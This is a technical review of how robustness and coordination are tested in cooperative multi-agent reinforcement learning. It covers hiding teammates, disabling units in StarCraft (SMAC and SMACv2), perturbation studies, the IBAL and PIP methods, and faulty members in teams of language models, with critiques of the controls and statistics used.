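In some tasks, teammates disappear from view during normal play, so their absence is familiar. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a cooking game in which each of two agents sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself. The paper's agent, PIP, uses its past observations to estimate where its partner is and what it will do next. PIP passes this estimate as a message to the part of its network that chooses actions.

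Yang and colleagues tested what the message contributes by setting it to zero while leaving the agent's observation and memory unchanged. This hardly affected PIP's choice of actions while the partner was in view. The effect grew once the partner had left the window, then shrank again after a long absence, when the estimate was presumably too uncertain to help much.

PIP was also tested with 12 partners it had never met, sorted into four groups by how often they were out of sight. In every group, PIP earned more with its estimate of the partner than without it, and the gap was largest for the partners hidden most often. We would expect this if the agent used what it had inferred about its partner. However, each group had only three partners, and partners that are hidden more often may also work differently.

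A message of zeros can itself be unfamiliar to the network. Zeros did little harm while the partner was in view, which suggests that they don't disrupt the network in general. But part of the message measures uncertainty about the partner's location. That uncertainty should be low when the partner is visible, so zeros may have done little harm only because they were closer to the normal message.

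Comparing separately trained versions avoids this problem because neither receives an altered input. In one kitchen layout, a version trained without the estimates earned an average reward of 181.6 (standard error 9.1), compared with 249.0 (standard error 12.2) for the full method, so information about an unseen partner does seem valuable in this game. The benefit was much less clear with a simpler method of generating training partners, where the estimates raised the reward from 163.3 to 183.1, a difference within the error.

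### Failing in full view

Agents can also fail to coordinate when they see everything. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests four agents that start in the centre of a 5-by-5 grid and must each reach a different goal. All four see the whole grid. Agents trained together earned an average of 990.0, close to the maximum, but teams combining agents from different training runs averaged 77.4.

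Four agents can be assigned to four goals in 24 ways, and each training run converges on its own convention. An agent teamed with agents from another run can see exactly where they are and still head for the same goal as one of them.

Despite its name, "state blocking" doesn't hide anything. It's a way of producing varied partners by taking away reward when they come close to a chosen state $\tilde s$:

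$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}.$$

$\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A partner that must avoid a certain state learns a different way of doing the task. The main agent then trains with many such partners and with copies of itself, on the original task with the original reward. Agents from different runs of this method averaged 957.2 when combined, only slightly below the 982.0 for agents from the same run.

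Replacing a teammate with one from another training run is therefore a useful test alongside hiding it. The team keeps the same number of working agents, and the game can produce every observation they receive. A team that wins with hidden teammates may still fail this test because it misjudges what a visible teammate is about to do. Unfamiliar input could also cause a failure, since the new teammate may lead the others into arrangements they never met in training.

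### When hiding makes no difference

A team's win rate may stay the same when teammates are hidden because its agents never used their teammates' positions. The team would then look robust even though it had no coordination to disrupt. This is a serious possibility in SMAC, where policies that observe only the time step and the agent's own identity can win some maps.

The version of MaskMA trained with 80% of units hidden seems to have learned to do without information that would have helped it. It won 82.8% of battles with full sight and 82.0% with the local view, but its win rate with full sight was eight percentage points lower than that of the version trained without masks.

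A tester should therefore check that agents respond to their teammates' positions before hiding the teammates. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) developed a way to check this in simulated football with two players on each side. At every step, they replaced one part of a player's observation, such as its teammate's position, with ten valid alternatives and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed.

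The ball's position had the largest effect throughout training. After about five billion training steps, the other players' positions began to matter more, and for a while the teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's. Over the same period the players stopped crowding around the ball and spread out, so the measure seems to track real changes in how they played together.

Liu, Lever and colleagues used this method only on a policy without memory, because memory of earlier steps may still contain the teammate's true position. For SMAC agents, which have memory, a tester could hold the memory fixed and change the observation for a single step, much as Yang and colleagues did with PIP's message. The simplest measure for QMIX would be how often its chosen action changes.

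The football study also tested players without altering their observations. In a set situation, one player had the ball, with both opponents ahead of it and a teammate on its left or right. Early in training, the player always dribbled, wherever its teammate was. Later it looked for a pass, and its actions depended on the teammate's position. A StarCraft tester could change one marine's starting position and see whether the others respond.

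Choosing battles in which seeing teammates should matter also helps. SMACv2 has a setting in which the first agent to see an enemy observes it normally, but each of the others may never be able to see it. An agent that can't see an enemy has more reason to watch where its teammates go. The list of legal actions can reveal a hidden enemy by showing that it is in range, so the test needs to prevent this. Ellis and colleagues ran this setting both with and without the list.

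### Controls for unfamiliar input

The simplest control for a hiding test is to zero numbers that carry no extra information. On 8m, a teammate's two coordinates already determine its distance, and a health entry above zero already shows that it is alive and in range. Zeroing the distance and visibility entries for all seven teammates changes 14 numbers, almost as many as the 15 changed by hiding three marines. Any fall in win rate would come from the network's response to unfamiliar input, not from missing information about teammates.

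A closer comparison would hide an irrelevant object described by the same number of entries as a teammate. SMAC has no such object, so a researcher would have to add one, such as a harmless neutral unit that wanders around the map, and train the team with it in view. If hiding this unit lowered the win rate as much as hiding a marine, lost information about the marine would be a poor explanation for the drop.

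The tester can also use plausible values instead of zeros, as in the football study. For a hidden marine, these could be the entries for a living marine recorded in another battle. They should come from one continuous recording, so that the marine doesn't jump around the map, and the tester must recalculate its distance and coordinates for each observer. The marine then doesn't appear to have died, but the agents receive false information, which may do more harm than having none. A lower win rate therefore shows that the agents use their teammates' positions, but not that they need them to win.

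The combination of results is more informative than any one of them.

| Teammates zeroed | Plausible substitutes | Redundant entries zeroed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Large fall | Little change | The agents rely on their teammates' positions |
| Large fall | Little change | Large fall | The network reacts badly to unfamiliar input |
| Large fall | Little change | Little change | The agents treat hidden teammates as dead |
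| Little change | Little change | Little change | The agents make little use of their teammates' positions |

Finally, a tester can hide one ally at a time. This keeps the input closer to normal, because one missing teammate is common in training, while seven missing at the first step of a battle is not. It also shows whether it matters which teammate is hidden. On MMM, if hiding the Medivac lowers the win rate far more than hiding a Marine, the agents probably use the Medivac's position, for instance to find it when they need healing. If the drop is the same whichever unit is hidden and depends only on how many entries are zero, unfamiliar input is the more likely cause.

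## Does robustness to one failure carry over to others?

A team whose units ignore each other can pass a test that hides teammates and still fail badly when one unit stops working. If each marine on 8m has memorised what to do at every time step and one of them stops working, the other seven keep following a plan made for eight.

Ellis and colleagues trained SMAC teams whose agents received only their identity number and the current time step, and used the results to argue for a new benchmark. Agents can still do well with so little information because a SMAC map's starting positions and enemy rules never change. On easy maps, these teams did as well as teams with normal observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, they did much worse but still had high win rates. They failed to learn a good policy only on 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor.

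None of those four maps is among the six in the IBAL comparison, so a high nominal win rate in that comparison need not involve any reaction to teammates. The enemy outnumbers the team on all four maps, and disabling a unit on an even map also leaves the team outnumbered. A useful control would be to disable one marine on 8m in a team that sees only the time step. If that team won about as often as QMIX, the test would give no evidence that QMIX's marines react to the failure.

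### Thirteen perturbations compared

The largest study of whether robustness carries over uses robots, traffic and power grids instead of StarCraft. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained teams without perturbations on 18 tasks, such as passing an object between two robot hands or flying drones in formation. They used MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose agents differ. By their count, training on each task with 34 versions of the settings, and five seeds for each version, gave 3,060 policies. They tested each policy in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

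One of the 27 tests is the normal task. The others apply 13 perturbations and score each in two ways. Robustness is the expected reward while perturbation $u$ is active. Resilience is the expected reward after it has ended, starting from the state $s_u$ in which it left the team:

$$J_{\text{robust}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi,u}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad J_{\text{resilience}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\,\middle|\,s_0=s_u\right].$$

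In one example, two drones with noisy observations got close to their goals but kept drifting off them. When the noise stopped, they reached the goals without trouble, so they were resilient but not robust. Dis-1 measures only robustness, because the disabled unit never recovers. In the closest StarCraft test of resilience, MaskMA's team of seven marines gained an eighth partway through.

Six of the perturbations alter observations and six alter actions. In each group, the changes are random, learned, or chosen to do immediate harm, and they affect either all agents slightly or one agent strongly. The last perturbation changes the environment, for example the traffic density.

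None of the 13 removes an agent. The closest one replaces one agent's actions with random or harmful ones. According to the main text, this happens 20% of the time, so the agent still does its job most of the time, but according to the appendix, the learned harmful policy takes over completely.

Nominal performance predicted robustness well under mild perturbations but less well under severe ones. The link weakened steadily as severity increased, and the correlation between severity and this weakening was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. SMAC is a poor test of this finding because nearly all nominal win rates there are close to 100%, which leaves little variation to predict from.

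Robustness to one kind of perturbation predicted robustness to another less well. MADDPG coped better with altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with altered observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's strength to the noise it adds to its actions throughout training. They also report that robustness when one agent is affected doesn't carry over to cases where all agents are affected, or vice versa.

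The statistics support a difference between kinds of perturbation better than a difference between perturbing one agent and perturbing all of them. Li and colleagues call these perturbations "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that some correlations are lower than others. The sample sizes also look too large. Thirteen perturbations form 78 pairs, but the comparison between kinds uses 156 values, as if each pair counted twice. The comparison between one agent and all uses 144 values, which is 12 times 12, so it may include each perturbation's perfect correlation with itself. With half the sample, the difference between kinds would still be significant for robustness, at about p = 0.01, but the difference between one agent and all probably would not.

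### Training against one attack

Li and colleagues trained without perturbations, so their correlations don't show whether preparing for one failure helps with another. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The table compares three earlier defences, both under the attack each was trained against and with one unit disabled.

| Training method | Own attack, 8m | One unit disabled, 8m | Own attack, MMM | One unit disabled, MMM |
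|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.5% | 21.9% | 98.0% | 67.3% |
| ROMANCE | 90.0% | 18.8% | 88.5% | 71.9% |
| WALL | 85.5% | 25.4% | 95.6% | 77.1% |
| QMIX, no defence | – | 13.3% | – | 51.0% |

With a unit disabled, the three defences beat QMIX by 16 to 26 percentage points on MMM, so their training seems to carry over there. On 8m they gain only 6 to 12 points, which is within the error. A team's win rate under the attack it was trained against does not predict the size of this benefit. On 3m, for example, WALL wins 83.3% of battles under Wolfpack but none with a marine disabled.

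Even a second failure of the same type can change the ranking, as it did for ERNIE on 1c3s5z.

### Training settings can matter more than the method

A method can also look more robust because its designers tuned it more carefully. Li and colleagues found that training settings affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of their 18 tasks. Using the best settings for each task raised nominal performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The same settings raised the robustness of ERNIE, one of the defences in the IBAL comparison, by 66%.

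Lee and colleagues kept the learning algorithm's standard settings and tuned only the settings that IBAL adds. Better settings for QMIX might narrow IBAL's lead. We can't estimate by how much, because Li and colleagues studied other algorithms and mostly other tasks.

The best settings also differ between tasks. Without a shared network for all agents, MAPPO's average reward fell from 18.6 to 11.6 on 3m but rose from 12,256 to 17,261 in a task where several agents control the legs of one simulated robot.

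Li and colleagues' percentages are probably too high, because they picked the best settings using the same scores they reported. Their version of early stopping, which raised robustness by 13.6% on average, has the same problem. It saves the checkpoint with the highest sum of nominal performance, robustness and resilience. The saved policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the final one only on the scores used to choose it, although they say it can't be worse.

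### How new was the disabled unit to IBAL?

Lee and colleagues also tuned IBAL on a test that they later reported. They chose its maximum group size, number of masked entries and minimum rate of disrupted actions by comparing different values on 2s3z and 8m with one unit disabled.

This weakens the Dis-1 results in two ways. The less serious one is luck. If four settings were equally good, the best of their four scores would on average be about one standard error too high. For IBAL on 8m, that is two or three percentage points, while its lead over QMIX is 74 points.

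The larger concern is that the chosen settings may suit this failure better than others. Lee and colleagues found that a maximum group size of one worked best on 2s3z, which matches the number of units that Dis-1 disables. A search with two disabled units might have led to a different choice.

IBAL's training closely resembles practice with a disabled unit on 2s3z, but less so on 8m. On 8m, the smaller group has zero to four marines, with each size equally likely, so it has exactly one marine in a fifth of battles. The algorithm overrides the group's actions at about a quarter of steps early in training and at up to five eighths later. Averaged over all battles, it replaces the actions of about 0.5 marines per step at first and up to 1.25 later.

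Dis-1 on 8m therefore involves a similar amount of disruption in a different form. One marine is disabled for the whole battle and usually stands still instead of retreating, and its teammates can see it.

Practice with unhelpful teammates probably doesn't fully explain IBAL's success, since the version without masked observations had the same practice but did substantially worse on 8m. IBAL also leads in most of the tests with reduced health. Its training doesn't include reduced health, and Lee and colleagues don't mention using these tests to choose settings, so the results are better evidence of carry-over than those from Dis-1.

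### Holding a failure back

A held-out failure is one that researchers use neither to train a team nor to choose its settings. For IBAL, they could tune on observation noise and run Dis-1 only once, after finalizing everything else. But IBAL's training already includes teammates that contribute little, so a less familiar failure would be more informative. For example, one marine could keep shooting but always aim at the healthiest enemy, which breaks the team's focus fire without removing any firepower. If people outside the project chose several such failures, the designers couldn't prepare for them, even unintentionally.

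The hardest tests of MARTA partly address whether robustness to one failure carries over to others. According to *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025), which presents MARTA, the pattern of faults, their probability or the faulty agent's behaviour can differ between training and testing. Changing only one of these at a time would show which differences a team can handle.

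Theoretical guarantees depend on the same distinction between familiar and unfamiliar changes. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, train a team for the worst case within a set $\mathcal P$ of possible environments. They prove that if the test environment belongs to this set, the learned values don't overestimate how well the team can do:

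$$P_{\text{test}}\in\mathcal P\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_{tot}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\le Q_{tot}^{P_{\text{test}}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a).$$

Here $\mathbf h$ stands for the agents' histories and $\mathbf a$ for their joint action. One of the sets that Qu and colleagues use contains every mixture

$$P=(1-\rho)P^0+\rho\,\nu,$$

where $P^0$ gives the normal probabilities of what happens next, $\nu$ can be any other probabilities, and $\rho$ limits the size of the change.

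A disabled marine doesn't fit into this set unless $\rho$ is close to 1. An order to shoot reduces the target's health if the marine is working but leaves the target unharmed if the marine is disabled. These outcomes barely overlap, so the mixture has to give $P^0$ almost no weight. But training multiplies future rewards by $1-\rho$, so with $\rho$ near 1 the team would almost ignore them. A guarantee against small changes in the environment therefore can't usefully be extended to cover the loss of a unit.

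### Disabled units on SMACv2

SMACv2's random line-ups and starting positions make memorised plans much less useful. Lee and colleagues tested IBAL on SMACv2 with five units on each side, using random noise, random actions, FGSM and IBAL's own attack. They report no results with disabled units.

| Units | QMIX, nominal | IBAL, nominal | QMIX, IBAL's attack | IBAL, IBAL's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
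| Terran | 60.9% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Zerg | 45.3% | 51.6% | 11.3% | 33.1% |
| Protoss | 54.7% | 77.2% | 5.4% | 50.4% |

IBAL has the highest win rates throughout, but the results may come from only two training runs per method. A one-win difference between two runs of 32 battles each gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and about two thirds of the reported standard deviations are multiples of that. If there were only two runs, the smaller gaps between methods are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

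Dis-1 would be more informative on SMACv2 than on SMAC, because a team would have to respond to what it saw to win there. *AIR* (2024), a paper on exploration in training, points out that some random line-ups are too unequal for any team to win every battle. To account for this, a tester should run each random start twice, with and without the disabled unit, and compare the results.

MessySMAC would make it easier to compare new results with old ones. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) describes it as an extension of SMAC that adds random starts and random observations to the original maps.

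### Measures besides the win rate

The win rate doesn't show how a team copes with a failure, and it can't distinguish between teams that always lose. On the four maps where no method wins with two units disabled, the number of enemies killed would show which teams came close. For teams that do win, Mguni and colleagues' measure of focused fire is a good measure to start with. More focus isn't always better, though, because shots at an enemy that is about to die anyway are wasted.

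Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECoBench*, offer other measures that a StarCraft tester could adapt. They study AI models that control household robots in a simulator, and they record how evenly the agents divide the work, how often their actions conflict and how often they fail to hand over an object. If agent $i$ completes a share $s_i$ of the finished subtasks, the division of labour among $n$ agents is

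$$\mathrm{DOL}=\frac{1-\sum_i s_i^2}{1-1/n}.$$

The measure of how evenly work is divided is 1 when all agents do equal amounts and 0 when one does everything. In StarCraft, $s_i$ could be each working unit's share of the damage. A conflict could be a shot at an enemy that other shots would already have killed, and a failed handover could be an injured marine retreating without a healthier one taking its place. The tester would still need to check that these measures predict victory, since dividing work evenly is of little use to a team with one very strong unit.

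### Faulty members in teams of language models

Researchers have also tested teams of language models by making one member unreliable. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarises a study that inserted mistakes into agents' responses and compared three team structures. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two. Letting agents challenge each other's work and adding a reviewer corrected up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. This remedy isn't available to SMAC's marines because they can't question one another.

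The household experiments removed communication instead of a team member. Success fell most in larger teams and in tasks where each agent could enter only some of the rooms and had to pass objects to the others. Losing communication did less harm when every agent could go anywhere and finish subtasks alone.
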